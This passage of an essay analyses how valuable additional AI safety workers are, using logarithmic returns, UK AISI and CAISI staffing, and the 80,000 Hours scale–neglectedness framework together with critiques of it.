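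If AI systems instead make every person ten times as productive, the next person is worth exactly as much as before on the logarithmic curve. This is because ln(10N) equals ln 10 + ln N, so everyone's combined output rises by a fixed amount, whatever the size of the workforce. On a flatter curve, with a = 0.5, the next person becomes about three times as valuable.

UK AISI's current work includes examples of both. It tests a model's attacks on a simulated network without hiring a hacker for each attempt, but people still have to build the network and decide what a successful attack means for national security. Its specialists also look for ways around chatbots' safeguards themselves, and testers who can think of new attacks will be useful as long as developers keep repairing the weaknesses they find.

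The British government's use of AI to repair its own computer systems may reduce the need for junior staff who search through code and increase the need for people who can judge which problems are serious. That would fit the preference for senior candidates in AI safety hiring, although a shortage of supervisors would also explain it.

A person's value may then depend more on computing power than on the number of colleagues. Erdil and colleagues point out that better software comes partly from the computing power available for experiments, so counting only researchers can mislead people about what drives progress. An institute that relies on AI systems and has a fixed budget must choose between another salary and more computing time. UK AISI has free access to public supercomputers, so the salary is the better choice there more often than at CAISI, which has far less money.

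### Objections to the argument

Some critics say that logarithmic returns are only a default assumption for problems we know nothing about. COVID-19 vaccines are a clear counterexample to logarithmic returns. At the start of the pandemic nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, yet raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because no one could have vaccinated billions of people for that sum. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. The usual reply is that early work can attract later money, which may make returns roughly logarithmic on average. That reply doesn't work for COVID vaccines, because the money would have come anyway. It is more convincing for AI testing, where a small team's early results helped persuade the British government to pay for a larger one.

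A problem may also have few workers for a good reason, such as being hopeless or about to be solved by someone else. 80,000 Hours accepts this and treats neglect as a useful sign only when the reasons for it are bad. It thinks bad reasons are common because society undervalues some groups, such as future generations. A reader who cares about those groups ten times as much as the average person should expect working on their behalf to have about ten times the impact, by the reader's own standards. This helps people choose careers according to their own values, but a government that represents average voters has less reason to follow the same advice.

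The result also depends on how one defines the problem. "Testing AI models for the British government" has about 100 technical workers and looks extremely neglected, while "making computer systems safe" has a vast workforce. 80,000 Hours warns that people can make a problem look more urgent by defining it narrowly, and asks them to use the same definition when they estimate its size and count its staff. The framework leaves out of N people who help by accident, such as company engineers who make a model more reliable in order to sell it. Instead, it lowers the estimate of how much a doubling of deliberate effort would solve. This correction is sound in principle, but someone still has to guess how large it should be.

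Others doubt that the three factors are the right tool. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three-factor framework for focus area selection* refers readers to a 2016 critique by Michael Dickens about cases where the framework doesn't apply, and also warns that the scores are hard to estimate accurately. 80,000 Hours replies that it uses the scores to compare problems and puts little weight on the absolute numbers. That defence is reasonable for a difference of 600, which could remain despite a few large errors. But errors alone could easily produce a difference of two to four, like the one between AI safety and nuclear nonproliferation.

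Finally, *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that people should prefer to work early because nobody knows when a danger will arrive, even though a newcomer's work could matter little once thousands of others have joined. Suppose there is an even chance that AI causes a crisis soon, when 100 people have worked on preventing it, or much later, when 10,000 have. Someone who joins now helps in both cases, so their expected benefit is half of k/100 plus half of k/10,000, or about 0.005k. Someone who joins after the early danger has passed helps only in the second case, so their expected benefit is half of k/10,000, or 0.00005k. The early worker is worth about 100 times as much, provided that what they learn about today's models is still useful for the models that cause the crisis.
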